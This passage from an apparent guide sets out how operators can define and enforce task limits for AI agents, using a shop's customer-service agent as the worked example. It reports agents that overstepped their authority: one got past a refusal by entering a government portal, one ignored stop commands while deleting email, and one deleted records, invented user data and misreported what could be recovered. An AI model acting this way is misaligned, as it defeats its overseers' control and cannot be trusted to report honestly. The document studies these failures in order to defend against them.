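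If the classifier checks every tool call instead of every session, false alarms accumulate over a session. With 30 calls in a session and a 5% false alarm rate on each, about 79% of permitted sessions would set off at least one alarm, assuming errors are independent. Keeping that share to 5% would require a false alarm rate of about 0.17% per call. Errors within a session probably tend to occur together, so fewer sessions would set off an alarm in practice, and the classifier could meet the 5% target with a somewhat higher rate per call.

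### What an "unsure" answer costs

The shop could block only the sessions that score above the 0.1% threshold and have the agent stop and ask about those between the 0.1% and 5% thresholds. Using the figures in the table, it would block 13 sessions, 12 of them correctly, and ask about 55, of which 7 would be outside the class and 48 would be ordinary. One session outside the class would still get through unnoticed.

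Compared with blocking all 68 flagged sessions, this turns 48 wrongful refusals into delays. If each question took an employee two minutes, the shop would spend nearly two hours a day on them, and most of the answers would be to let the agent continue.

The answer also has to come from someone with authority over the agent's limits. A customer who wants tax advice will readily confirm that it counts as customer service. An employee who approves 48 ordinary requests a day may stop reading them carefully. Anthropic found that newer Claude Code users let the agent act without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users, and Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to watching the work. Watching may suit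 a programmer at a screen, but nobody at the shop is watching each refund.

*MasDrift* (2026) labels each tool call a match, a mismatch or uncertain. A mismatch requires positive evidence that the call exceeds the permitted limits, and if the checking model fails, the result is "uncertain", never permission. *Beyond Static Sandboxing* instead makes sessions with no clear type read-only by default. At that system's rate of 12%, 120 of the shop's sessions a day would be read-only, and none of those customers could get a refund.

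Agents also stop on their own. In Anthropic's study, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. About 13% of its stops were to clarify vague or incomplete requests, and 11% were to get approval. Anthropic cautions that the agent may not stop at the right moments, so a shop could treat these questions as extra protection but couldn't rely on them.

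### Matching the task to permissions

An operator can also compare the request directly with the permissions the agent asks for, without labeling the task. In the design by El Helou and colleagues, a trusted program records the user's original request. When the agent asks for access to tools, a server checks that against the user's request and grants only the access the user's request seems to need. The permissions expire when the task ends.

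The researchers tried two ways of checking whether a requested tool fits the task. In the first, a language model describes the ideal tool for the task, and the system finds the real tool with the most similar description and checks whether the agent asked for that one. The second gives GPT-4o the task and the requested tool and asks whether they fit. To test both methods, the researchers collected tools from 12 public servers and had GPT-4o write realistic tasks that needed one, two or three of those tools without naming them. They then mixed in requests for wrong tools, 80% of which came from the same server as the right one.

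On tasks that needed one tool, the similarity method almost never granted a wrong tool, but it refused 45% of the right ones. Asking the model directly worked much better, although its accuracy fell as tasks needed more tools:

| Tools the task needs | Accuracy | Needed tools granted |
|---|---|---|
| One | 96% | 99% |
| Two | 86% | 82% |
| Three | 72% | 57% |

An agent that needs three tools usually can't finish its task if it lacks one. If each tool has a 57% chance of approval and the decisions are independent, all three are approved only 19% of the time. El Helou and colleagues measured this combined effect as a wrongful refusal rate of 0.78 for three-tool tasks. On a public dataset whose tasks often read like lists of steps, the matcher granted 86% of the needed tools even for three-tool tasks, but customers seldom write that way.

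The matcher's refusals are less likely to be correct when wrong tools are requested less often. The reported scores imply that about half of the requested tools in the test were wrong. If only 20 of every 1,000 were wrong, then on two-tool tasks the matcher would refuse about 18 of the wrong tools and about 176 of the right ones, so fewer than one refusal in ten would be correct.

*CAPMAS* (Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher, 2026) describes a system that chooses permissions before the agent starts, using embeddings to grant only the few closest in meaning to the request. For a question about the salary of a project's leader, for example, it grants permission to read project and personnel records. Any agent that takes over part of the job can narrow this access but not widen it. Choosing from more than 3,100 operations, the system found every permission a request needed about 90% of the time,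 in under 20 milliseconds. It also removed 99.5% of the unnecessary permissions an agent would have had with the user's full access.

This is a very useful limit, since access seems to predict damage better than task class does. But a permission doesn't restrict the purpose for which an agent uses its access. An agent with access to personnel records can use them for a payroll query or for office gossip, and one with permission to read the recruitment inbox can rank the people who wrote to it. A permission fixed in advance can also miss details of the task. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) gives the example of a request to transfer a quarter of one bank balance to another bank, where the right amount depends on the balance at the time. It proposes using the stated task as the authorisation, so that the agent may do only what faithfully carrying out the task requires.

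### What a model provider can see

The company that supplies the model often has much less evidence than the operator. Anthropic, for example, can't reliably link requests on its developer interface into sessions. It can examine a tool call together with the instructions and conversation that came with it, but not how calls from separate requests combine. If an operator splits the review of 40 job applications into 40 requests and ranks the applicants in its own software, each request may look like summarising a document.

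Anthropic also can't tell from a request whether a person reviews the result. Its classifiers may return "not inferable", and its privacy rules prevent staff from reading the underlying conversations to check.

In Claude Code, its own product, Anthropic can follow each session from start to finish. A later Anthropic study covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people. The company can therefore recognise tasks fairly well in this product, but only call by call in another. A provider may be able to enforce a ban on work that is recognisable in a single request, such as writing malware, but the operator has to check a limit such as "customer service only".

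### Why a vehicle has an easier job

An automated car can look up its road type, because satellite positioning and sensors place it on a map that already labels each stretch of road. The car can be wrong, for example when a service road runs beside a motorway, but the next reading can correct the mistake. Two people at the roadside would also agree on the road type.

When an agent has general tools, its task class meets the observability requirement much less well than road type does. A map can show what type of road a vehicle is on, but whether an edit to figures.csv counts as coding or bookkeeping depends on why somebody wanted it. Even people who read the whole conversation often disagree about the label.

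An operator can make tasks easier to tell apart by separating the access each one uses. The shop could give refunds their own account, folder and set of tools, and require a new session to enter any other area. Software could then identify the agent's area from the account in use, without a classifier. This would reliably show which records and payments the agent could reach, but not what it was writing in its replies, so the customer with the tax question might still get an answer.

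## Handling compound tasks and changes of task within a session

Separate accounts and a new session for each area of work are practical when every request belongs to one class, but many requests span several. A customer who returns a kettle may also want to know when the replacement will come and why the shop charged her twice in March, and the shop can't reasonably ask her to start three conversations. The task can also change during a session, sometimes without anyone asking for it.

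### Four ways a session comes to cover several classes

A compound task needs several classes from the start. For example, a manager might ask an agent to find out why kettle sales fell last month, correct the product page and write to the customers who complained. That takes data analysis, coding and customer service, which is clear from the request before the agent makes any tool calls.

In other sessions the user changes the request. A customer asks where her parcel is, learns that it will be a week late, and tells the agent to cancel the order and put the money towards a more expensive model. The operator can see this change too, because it arrives in a message. Instructions that have outlasted their purpose are harder to deal with. Suppose the manager lets the agent pay every refund without a check while a delivery firm is on strike. The strike ends, nobody withdraws the instruction,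 and the agent keeps paying. *Agentic AI and the Ship of Theseus*, by Wee, summarises a relevant rule from American agency law, which covers people who act on behalf of others. An agent's authority ends when the agent should reasonably conclude from changed circumstances that the person they act for would no longer agree. Wee notes that the rule doesn't apply directly to AI systems, and she writes about system updates, not changes of task. But a drafter can borrow the idea by giving every temporary permission an end date.

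An agent may also widen its task to get past an obstacle. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes tests of an office assistant whose job was to file requests for access to company systems. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the agent skipped the request and, within seconds, tried to grant the access itself without being told to. The user's goal had not changed, and no message marked the move from requesting access to granting it.

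Finally, a lead agent may hand parts of the work to sub-agents without passing on the user's conditions. Suppose a manager asks for a report on competitors' prices and says to use only public pages. The lead agent tells a sub-agent to "get the prices" and leaves out the condition. The sub-agent then logs in to a supplier's private catalogue with the company's account, which is consistent with its own instructions but not with the manager's.

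Access systems often fail to catch this because they check permission only once. Help Net Security's *Your IAM was built for humans, AI agents don't care* (2026) describes such systems as assuming that whoever passed the first check is still the same entity, doing the same thing, at step twelve of a chain of agents. The article recommends authorising every step, and adds that some sub-agents exist for only seconds, so the access reviews that companies run on employees would come too late. Veski and colleagues' rule that delegated access may only be narrowed does limit what a sub-agent can reach, but it can't restore a condition that the lead agent failed to pass on.

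### How success rates combine in a compound task

Suppose tests show that the manager's agent succeeds at 95% of data analysis tasks, 90% of coding tasks and 85% of customer-service tasks. If failures in the three are independent, the chance that the whole request goes right is

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.85 ≈ 0.73.

So the agent gets something wrong in more than one request in four, although none of its three rates looks alarming.

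Failures may not be independent. An agent that misunderstands the request will probably get all three parts wrong, so more sessions go entirely right than if failures were independent. With these three rates, the overall figure can't exceed 85%, the rate of the weakest part. It also can't fall below 70%, because the failure rates of 5%, 10% and 15% add up to 30% if no session contains two failures.

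These limits assume that each rate still holds inside the compound task, which is a bigger assumption than independence. The 90% for coding comes from tests in which people described the fault. In the compound task, the description comes from the agent's own analysis, which may be correct but badly organised, or may name the wrong page. Multiplying the rates is only correct if the coding rate is the one that applies after a successful analysis, which tests of coding alone don't measure.

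A compound task can also exceed a failure limit that each of its classes meets. If the agent fails in exactly 1% of sessions in each of three classes, about 3% of requests that need all three will fail. To keep the whole request at 1%, each class would need a failure rate of about 0.33%. Showing that takes about 900 clean sessions per class, or 2,700 in total. Testing the combination directly takes 299 clean sessions, because each session is one complete request. For any combination that customers often ask for, testing it whole takes fewer sessions and also shows whether the parts work together.

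### Leaving the class and exceeding permission

An agent can finish every part of a task correctly and still do something that nobody allowed. An action is out of authorization if the person who gave the task did not permit it, whether or not the action belongs to the task class. The table shows the possible combinations of task class and authorization for an agent that a company allows to handle only e-mail.

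| | The user permitted it | The user did not permit it |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the task class | Suggesting which e-mails to delete | Deleting them when the user asked only for suggestions |
| Outside the task class | Correcting a spreadsheet formula because the user asked | Paying an invoice that it found in the inbox |

The task bound forbids everything in the bottom row, including the spreadsheet formula, where the only harm in most cases is that the company didn't plan for the work. The bound doesn't prevent the e-mail deletions. Sorting and deleting messages is e-mail work, so a classifier would correctly label the session as permitted, even though the user lost messages she wanted to decide about herself.

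Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, explains how this happens. People authorise a task in ordinary language, but the agent chooses the individual operations, and each can look reasonable even if the sequence ends badly. A record might show that a user approved 47 operations without showing what they would lead to. In two of Huang's cases, agents caused harm without leaving their class. A researcher at Meta gave an agent access to her e-mail to sort her messages, and it began deleting them in bulk. She sent stop commands from her phone, but it continued until she terminated the program. In the other case, an investor was building a product with a coding agent and had written his main limits in capital letters. On the ninth day the agent deleted 1,206 records about executives, invented some 4,000 false user records and told him, wrongly, that he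 could not recover the data.

### A research task that went past a refusal

The best-known case of this kind began in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines. According to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026), the agent asked for certain data and was refused. It then entered an older portal of Services Australia, the government's social services agency, and copied unpublished health statistics and internal files. The statistics were aggregates, and the government believes the agent did not access personal data.

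OpenAI noticed the hack on 11 August, while reviewing what its models had done in training, and told the Australian government on 10 September. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), OpenAI said its models had been trying to look up answers and "took actions we did not intend". Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*, citing ABC News, quotes the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, as saying that the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer".

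"Research" accurately describes the whole session, so an operator who had limited the agent to research would have had no grounds for an alarm. The refusal was the useful signal. OpenAI's remedy also concerns access. In October, its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary committee that the company now watches its models in real time during tests, and that an alarm sounds if they interact with the internet in an unexpected way. Kwon said this helped OpenAI report another case faster, telling the New South Wales state government within 48 hours.

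By November the government had accepted its review's recommendations, including compulsory reporting when a model acts "out of control". Infobae notes that the announcement doesn't define that phrase. A definition based on the kind of work being done would not cover the case that prompted the rule.

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because of a similar fault. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. A shorter list of permitted task classes would not obviously have fixed this failure to respect permission, since a model can exceed its scope in any class.

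### AuthorizationBench: how often agents exceed their permission

Incidents don't show how common this behaviour is. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured it in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* with a benchmark called AuthorizationBench. They collected 44 real cases from online forums, news reports, legal and policy documents, and research papers. In each case, an agent had gone beyond what its user allowed. For each one they wrote an "authorization contract" that lists the user's instruction, the criteria for finishing the task, and the specific actions that the instruction did not allow. They expanded these cases into 286 tasks by changing the setting, the stakes or the source of pressure. The tasks cover ten domains, including software development, finance, travel and personal life.

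In one AuthorizationBench task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and lets it consult a forum. The agent finds the right fix but also posts sensitive code to the forum from the user's account. AuthorizationBench judges completion and authorization separately, so it counts the task as complete and the post as unauthorized.

Zhang and colleagues put the agents in a simulated environment where the forbidden action was possible, to see what they would do without a barrier. Every task could also be finished in a permitted way. A language model played the user, replying only when the agent contacted it, approving proposals within the instruction and refusing the others. The researchers ran four models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3) at two levels of reasoning effort in three agent programs, for a total of 24 configurations and 6,864 runs. Another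 model judged each run. A person independently labelled 100 of the runs and agreed with that model on completion in all 100 and on authorization in 97.

The agents took an unauthorized action in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for the best configuration to 26.6% for the worst.

| Comparison | Runs with an out-of-authorization action | Could chance explain the gap? |
|---|---|---|
| Low against high reasoning effort | 19.3% against 19.1% | Yes |
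| Forbidden action does direct harm, against no direct harm | 17.9% against 20.8% | Yes |
| Malicious instructions planted in the task, against ordinary pressure | 17.6% against 23.5% | Very unlikely |
| Agent asked the user before finishing, against did not ask | 14.0% against 21.6% | Very unlikely |

Agents overstepped their permission about as often in the runs where they finished the task as they did overall. They finished in 6,327 runs and overstepped in 1,209 of those (19.1%). Agents finished without overstepping in 74.6% of all runs, compared with the roughly 74.5% expected if finishing and overstepping were unrelated. A drafter therefore can't substitute domain scores from other benchmarks for a test of authorization, because a model can improve from 80% to 95% on a domain's tasks and still overstep as often as before.

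Ordinary pressures led to more overstepping than planted instructions did. They included vague requests, an urgent item next to the one the user had asked about, and a permitted route that took more steps than a shortcut. These pressures are common in offices, and defences against attackers would not help with any of them.

The 19.2% comes from tasks that all descend from cases in which an agent had already exceeded its permission, and each task contains something that encourages overstepping. A routine request to look up an order has no such encouragement, so the figure doesn't estimate how often agents overstep in everyday use, although Zhang and colleagues write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its permission in one of them. The figure may also leave out some overstepping, because the judge looked only for the forbidden actions listed in each contract.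 The runs were short, with at most 35 turns and five minutes, and the Australian case suggests that longer work gives an agent more obstacles to get around.

How often a model oversteps also depends on the program around it. GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in about 14% of runs in two of the programs and 18.9% in the third.

### Would it help if the agent asked?

The agents asked the user a question before finishing in 31.8% of runs. They overstepped in 14.0% of those runs, compared with 21.6% of the others. After adjusting for model, program, reasoning effort and domain, Zhang and colleagues still found that the odds of overstepping were about 40% lower when the agent had asked a question.

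This is an association, and they say that studies with real users are needed before anyone calls it a benefit of asking. Agents may ask mainly when the boundary is easy to notice, and in those tasks they might have behaved well anyway. The simulated user was also better than most real users, because it never tired of questions and never approved a forbidden action by mistake. Even if asking caused the whole difference, an agent that asked every time would still overstep in about 14% of these tasks, so a shop with a 1% limit can't rely on questions alone.

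Agents also ask less often than they seem to think they should. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested this with 156 short scenarios, each with an instruction, some context and one proposed action. A model could act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse. The scenarios include 48 pairs meant to differ in only one feature: whether the user requested the action, how much is at stake, whether anyone can undo it, or whether other people will see it. In one pair, the agent proposes moving a meeting to 3 pm. The user asked for this in one version, but in the other only wanted to hear about calendar conflicts.

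Ten models judged every scenario five times. In these judgments, they treated an action as nearly off limits if the user had not requested it, and each model's willingness to act fell by 78 to 100 percentage points. Three computer-science students who labelled the same scenarios were less strict. Their votes for acting fell only from 81% to 53%, and in 8 of the 12 unrequested cases most of them would still have let the agent go ahead.

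Pochampally then gave the models 48 of the scenarios as tasks to carry out, with simulated tools and without showing them the proposed action. Every model stopped to ask less often than it had when judging, and one model's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. This fits with AuthorizationBench, where agents published a forbidden post even though they would probably recognise it as forbidden. In the judging test, the models were asked about a doubtful action that someone had already picked out, whereas an agent doing a task has to notice for itself that its next tool call is doubtful.

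The order of the options and the wording of the question also changed the results, by up to 52.5 points for one model. Agreement with the students was misleading too, because a simple keyword rule, which Pochampally wrote after seeing the scenarios, agreed with the students more often than eight of the ten models but changed its answer in only 9 of the 48 pairs. An operator who buys an agent because it "knows when to ask" should therefore request results from tests in which the agent had to do the work.

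More encouragingly, when Pochampally stated the rules explicitly, the three models tested followed them almost perfectly, with a balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on cases where the model should act and on cases where it should not) of at least 97.3%. These were mostly short cases in which the answer followed from a written policy. Explicit wording is worth having, but it probably has less effect in longer sessions, as the results of Hong and colleagues for GPT-5 suggest.

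### What users notice

Users are the last check on an agent that neither stopped nor asked. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) examines 163,487 posts about AI agents, written in eight Reddit communities between January 2025 and June 2026. With a language model's help, it identifies 4,367 posts that describe an agent handling delegated work in a way its user had not expected, such as exceeding the request, taking consequential actions without approval, or claiming to have done something it hadn't. It sorts these complaints into 23 categories and excludes cases where the agent was simply unable to do the task, such as failing to fix a bug.

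The posts can't show how common these failures are, because people tend to post about unusual or infuriating experiences and several of the communities are about coding. Mittal and colleagues use the posts only to find out which kinds of failure exist. The classifier was nearly always right when it labelled a post as a failure, but it missed about a third of the failures that human readers found.

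Researchers showed 73 experienced agent users concrete scenarios to learn about the frequency and severity of failures. Participants considered the failures they rated most severe to be the hardest to notice. Those who had experienced a failure thought it easier to notice than those who only considered it plausible. This is a problem for any arrangement that relies on the user to object, because newcomers are least likely to spot the worst problems. One of the most common failures, an agent that keeps running without making progress, had received very little research attention. Exposure of sensitive information, which the fewest participants had encountered, had an established research community. The survey measured perceptions in a small group, so it can't show how many serious failures went unnoticed.

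### Three rules for a change of task, and what each costs

If neither the agent nor the user reliably notices when a task changes, the operator has to decide in advance how to handle changes, and there are three obvious rules to choose from.

The shop could **permit only combinations tested together**. It might test "refund plus replacement order" as one class, with its own 299 clean sessions, and refuse any mixture it hasn't tested. This is the only rule under which the shop measures hazards that arise from the mixture itself, but it requires much more testing. Ten classes form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and testing them all to the 1% limit would take about 49,000 clean sessions, compared with about 3,000 for the ten classes separately. In practice, the shop would test the few mixtures that are common in its past correspondence, and customers with unusual requests would have to wait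 for a person. The rule also works badly when a user adds something halfway through, since any message can turn a tested session into an untested one.

A session can be held to the strictest rule of any task class it involves. If refunds need a person's approval and delivery questions don't, a session that includes both needs approval throughout. This rule is easy to write, requires no new tests, and resembles how the European Commission treats a recruitment agent that ranks candidates and also books interviews. However, it delays the harmless part of the work. A customer who mentions a refund in her first message would wait for an employee before she could find out where her parcel is. If many sessions involve a strict class, nearly all the work ends up under the strictest rule.

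Applying the strictest rule among a compound task's categories can be too weak. Reading the customer list and sending e-mail may each be allowed without approval, yet together they can leak the list. A drafter who chooses this approach has to ban dangerous combinations explicitly.

Soto (2026), in *When One Task Becomes Another*, recommends requiring fresh permission for "material task transitions". She is concerned about agents that keep their legitimate goal but exceed their original authority to get around an obstacle. The surrounding system should then decide whether the new action is allowed, because the agent is focused on finishing the task. DelegationBench supports this, since models that judge a question sensibly when asked often don't raise it while working.

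Biometric Update describes one way to do this, in which each approval specifies the agent, the user's account, the item and a single permitted action. The approval expires if unused, and a different item or level of access needs a new one. For riskier requests, the user confirms with something the agent can't produce, such as a passkey. Under this design, the agent in the earlier example could still file an access request but could not grant it.

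Requiring an employee to approve each change of task interrupts their work. If 300 of the shop's 1,000 daily sessions change task twice and each approval takes two minutes, employees spend 20 hours a day on approvals. The system also has to detect each change, and its classifier will sometimes be wrong. Finally, the employee's answer has to make clear what the agent may do. In DelegationBench, a plain "yes" resolved simple questions about permission 97.5% of the time, but it was much less reliable when the agent had combined a request for permission with a request for information. For example, if the agent asks "Shall I delete the old file, and which of these two is it?", a "yes" doesn't tell it which file to delete.

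How burdensome the rule is depends on which changes count as material. Wee proposes that, for consequential uses, the original mandate should list which changes to a system may proceed without approval and which must go back to a person. The same kind of list works for changes of task. A sensible version would let the agent continue when only the task's label changes, but stop it when it needs a new tool, account, recipient or type of record. The agent could then move from answering a delivery question to explaining the returns policy without approval, but would need approval to move from reading about a refund to paying it.

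No single rule handles all four cases well. Tested combinations suit compound tasks that the operator can foresee. When a user changes the request, a reasonable default is for the agent to get new permission from someone with authority over its limits. For sub-agents, the strictest rule is the safest of the three because the sub-agent inherits every restriction of the original task. That works only if software attaches the restrictions, since a lead agent may leave them out. An agent that meets an obstacle should stop and ask, whatever class the workaround belongs to.

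### Leaving an operational design domain

An automated vehicle faces a version of this problem when it reaches the edge of its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions it is designed to drive in. Under UN Regulation 157, either the driver must take over or the car must stop safely. Both outcomes depend on conditions that an agent may not meet.

The task classes that a compound task needs are clear from the request, so the operator can have the agent list them and get approval for all of them before it starts. A change of request is less predictable, but it arrives in a message that software can check before the agent continues. A program can also detect a hand-over to a sub-agent.

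Obstacles resemble the regulation's unplanned events, such as road construction. When a system refuses access or rejects a payment over the limit, the refusal is probably the clearest sign of a boundary that an agent will meet during its work. An operator can make the software treat every refusal as the edge of the domain. The agent may then report the refusal and continue with other parts of the task, but it may not look for another way to the same data or effect until a person allows it. This would sometimes block a legitimate alternative, such as a published copy of the same statistics, until somebody approved it. An agent researching health spending would have needed such an approval in June.

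Handing control to a person is harder for an agent than for a car, which always has a driver in the seat. An agent's user may have left after starting the job, and even a user at the keyboard may not know what the last 40 tool calls did. A useful hand-over therefore has to include a short account of what the agent has finished, what it hasn't, and which action it would take next. The software should compile the list of completed actions from its own log, because agents sometimes report actions they didn't take.

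A stopped car is in a condition that everyone recognises, but the state an agent leaves behind depends on when it stops. If it stops between cancelling an order and paying the refund, the customer has neither the goods nor the money. For each task class, the operator has to mark the points where the agent can stop without leaving something half done, and say what happens to work it can't finish, for example by restoring the order. Some pairs of actions should have no stopping point between them.

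A stop control has to work even if the agent doesn't cooperate. The researcher at Meta sent the agent messages telling it to stop, but it kept deleting her e-mails until she shut the program down. A stop button that cut off the agent's tools would have ended the deletions the first time she pressed it.

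## Writing the bound and enforcing it: a customer-service agent worked through

The shop now wants its agent to answer questions about orders, change delivery addresses and issue refunds. Its first draft of a task bound is "This agent is for customer service only." This wording allows the agent to refund a 900-dollar order, redirect a stranger's parcel, or promise a voucher to a customer who threatens to sue. A classifier would label all three sessions as customer service and flag none of them.

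### From "customer service" to a strong bound

O*NET's task statements don't mention accounts or spending limits, so the shop names the three jobs in its own words. It records the nearest O*NET entries, with the version number, for its auditor. It also adds a class for personal requests and excludes it from the agent's permitted tasks.

The three jobs stay separate because mistakes in them cause different harms. A wrong answer misleads a customer, a wrong refund loses money, and a wrong address sends the parcel to someone else. The shop also separates out gift-card refunds, which its agent mishandles 6% of the time, and leaves them to employees. To support its 1% limit on failures, the shop needs 299 test sessions without a failure for each of the three jobs, or 897 in all.

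Rating each job by the worst action its tools allow affects the wording for addresses most. A thief who persuades the agent to redirect a parcel gets the goods, and nobody can reverse that once the van has left. If the agent reads out the stored address, the thief also learns where the customer lives. The shop therefore permits address changes only before dispatch and only after the customer enters a code sent to the phone or e-mail already on the account. It also limits the look-up tool to show the agent the town but not the street.

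Published retail scores were too imprecise to support the 1% limit, so the shop relies on its own test sessions. It ran those in text chat with one version of the model, so the bound covers only that channel and version. The agent must also take no part in deciding which customers may pay in instalments, because that means assessing a person's creditworthiness, which Annex III of the EU AI Act lists as high-risk.

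The shop gives refunds and address changes separate tools, so that it can identify the task from the tool call instead of depending on a classifier. When a session moves from discussing a refund to paying it, the customer must give fresh permission by pressing a button that shows the amount. The shop also needs to ban redirecting a parcel and then claiming a refund on the same order. Both steps are on the permitted list, but a thief who combined them would have both the goods and the money.

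The finished bound looks like this:

| Part | Wording | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted tasks | Answer questions about the signed-in customer's orders and the shop's published policies. Change the address of an order before dispatch. Refund an order under 50 dollars within 30 days of delivery. | Code for addresses and refunds; instructions and a model-based check for answers |
| Excluded tasks | Gift-card refunds; vouchers and other compensation; changes to a customer's e-mail, phone number or password; decisions or advice about instalments; legal, tax or medical advice; personal requests | Code and missing tools for account changes and payments; a model-based check for advice and promises |
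| Tools | Look up an order, change an address, refund, reply, hand over to an employee. No browser, command line or outgoing e-mail. | The tool list |
| Money limits | Under 50 dollars for each order, to the original payment method; 10,000 dollars a day in total | The payment system |
| Confirmation | A code for an address change; a button showing the amount for a refund | Code |
| Combinations | No refund on an order that the agent has redirected | Code |
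| Requests outside the list | Decline, hand over to an employee with a summary from the log, and continue with any permitted part. After a refused tool call, do not look for another way. | Instructions and the hand-over tool |
| Evidence | Model version, text chat, 299 clean sessions for each task | The software won't start with another version |
| Review | A new tool, model or channel; a parcel sent to a stranger; more than 1% failures in a monthly sample; a change in the mix of requests; otherwise every six months | A named employee, with alerts from the log |

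### Where the task names matter and where the limits do

Even if the agent ignored all its instructions, the payment system would refuse the 900-dollar refund. The money limits also cap the losses from mistakes that the tests allow. If the agent pays 300 refunds a day and 1% of them are wrong, the shop loses less than 150 dollars a day. If a faulty update made every refund wrong, the daily limit would stop the loss at 10,000 dollars. The 50-dollar limit has to apply to the whole order, because a limit on each payment would let a customer claim back a 120-dollar order in three payments of 40 dollars.

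Tool limits don't restrict what the agent writes, so it could still promise a voucher that it can't issue. To limit replies, the shop depends on the task names in the agent's instructions and in whatever checks its replies. Testers also need the names to choose which sessions to sample, employees need them to know which requests will reach them, and a lawyer needs them to compare the agent's uses with Annex III.

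### Tool lists and rules in ordinary code

The tool list is the easiest limit to enforce, and its effect can be large. Hong and colleagues tested GPT-5 as an assistant for medical records. When it had two general tools for sending requests to the records system, it broke a safety rule in 39% of runs. With eight specific tools instead, that fell to 23%, though it completed 59% of tasks rather than 64%. Violations were still common with the specific tools, because a tool for ordering medicine can be used to order the wrong medicine.

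The next layer is a program that checks each tool call before it runs. *AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a small language for writing the rules such a program applies. Each rule has a triggering event, a condition to check and a response. In the paper's example, the event is a money transfer, the condition is that the recipient isn't a family member, and the response is to pause and ask the user. Other responses are to stop, carry out a set action instead, or have the model re-examine its plan.

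For the shop's refund tool, such a rule works as follows:

1. The agent proposes a refund and gives the order number.
2. A program holds the call and finds the order in the shop's database.
3. The program checks the owner, price, delivery date and payment method, and whether anyone has already refunded or redirected the order.
4. If every check passes and the customer has pressed the button, the program pays. Otherwise it refuses and tells the agent why.

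The program should take the customer's identity from the login and the price from the database. In the airline checks by Hong and colleagues, the agent supplies the user's identity, so a customer who deceives the agent about who he is might also get past the check.

These checks add only milliseconds. Wang and colleagues report that their rules stopped more than 90% of unsafe actions by coding agents. They also applied the language to automated vehicles, with events such as entering a roundabout or the start of rain. In both settings a person has to define the condition, for example by keeping the list of family members up to date. When a language model wrote the rules for household robots, about 96% of the actions they flagged were hazardous, but they missed 29% of the hazards. The shop has so few tools that an employee can write its rules by hand.

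### How many rules code can enforce

Hong and colleagues call these checks symbolic guardrails, meaning that a program applies them by fixed logic, whereas in a neural guardrail another model judges what the agent is doing. They reviewed 80 benchmarks for agent security and safety to see how widely code could help. In 49, the designers gave the agent no safety rules, and in another 19 they gave only goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", without defining the word. Only five benchmarks, all for domain-specific agents, had checkable rules for the agent's behaviour across tasks, and none of the 55 for general-purpose agents did. This is a good argument for narrow task classes, because a drafter can list the rules for paying refunds but not the rules for doing whatever a user asks.

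They then took the written policies for three domain-specific agents and sorted the rules by whether code could enforce them. Finally, they ran the agents with and without the checks:

| Agent | Rules that code could enforce | Model | Runs that broke such a rule without the checks | Tasks completed without the checks | Tasks completed with the checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline customer service | 42 of 51 | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
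| Airline customer service | 42 of 51 | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| In-car voice assistant | 17 of 18 | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records | 34 of 57 | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

Code could enforce 93 of the 126 rules, or 74%. Simple measures were enough for 88 of those 93. Most often the code compared the tool call with stored data, and in other cases it used a fixed message or required a confirmation. The other five, all in medical records, needed something more elaborate, such as tracking where information flows.

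With the checks in place, violations of these rules fell to zero because the program refuses every call that breaks one. The agents still completed at least as many tasks, probably because each refusal comes with an explanation, so the agent can try a permitted alternative instead of finishing with a wrong result. The gains for the car assistant and the medical records are too large to be chance, but those for the airline might be, since that test has only 50 tasks.

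The 74% is a less certain guide to other companies. Two of the policies come from researchers' benchmarks, and language models wrote the third, for medical records. The researchers also left out ten enforceable medical rules because writing them took medical knowledge they lacked, such as the right dosage units for each drug. A shop knows its own refund policy, so it shouldn't have that problem.

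The rules that code could not enforce concerned the agent's tone, invented information, the order of steps in a conversation, and common sense. The shop has rules of each kind: be polite, don't make up a delivery date, ask for the order number before discussing the problem, and don't offer compensation unless the customer asks for it. A drafter can sometimes replace such a rule with a cruder one that code can check. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the compensation tools until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". Most customers who deserve compensation would never get it under that rule, but a company may prefer this to relying on the agent to follow the original rule. The shop avoids the problem by giving its agent no compensation tool.

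### When the label is right and the check is missing

Meta's AI-assisted account-recovery system for Instagram, High Touch Support, sent password links to people locked out of their accounts. It lacked a working check, and accounts were breached. According to Gizmodo's *Meta says thousands of Instagram accounts were breached*, the breach began on 17 April 2026, and Meta discovered it 44 days later, on 31 May. The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* give the number of people affected as 20,225.

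Several news outlets reported that attackers had persuaded the chatbot to link their own e-mail addresses to other people's accounts. According to TechRadar's *Meta reveals over 20,000 Instagram accounts hacked and stolen* (2026), Meta said the tool worked as intended. It blamed a bug in separate code, which meant that nothing confirmed that the e-mail address in the request belonged to the account. Meta plans to repair that check before it restarts the tool.

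Either way, "account recovery" accurately described every one of those sessions, so a stricter definition of the task would have made no difference. A working comparison between two e-mail addresses would have stopped the links. The shop's address changes carry the same risk, so the code goes to the contact details already on the account, and the agent has no tool for changing those details.

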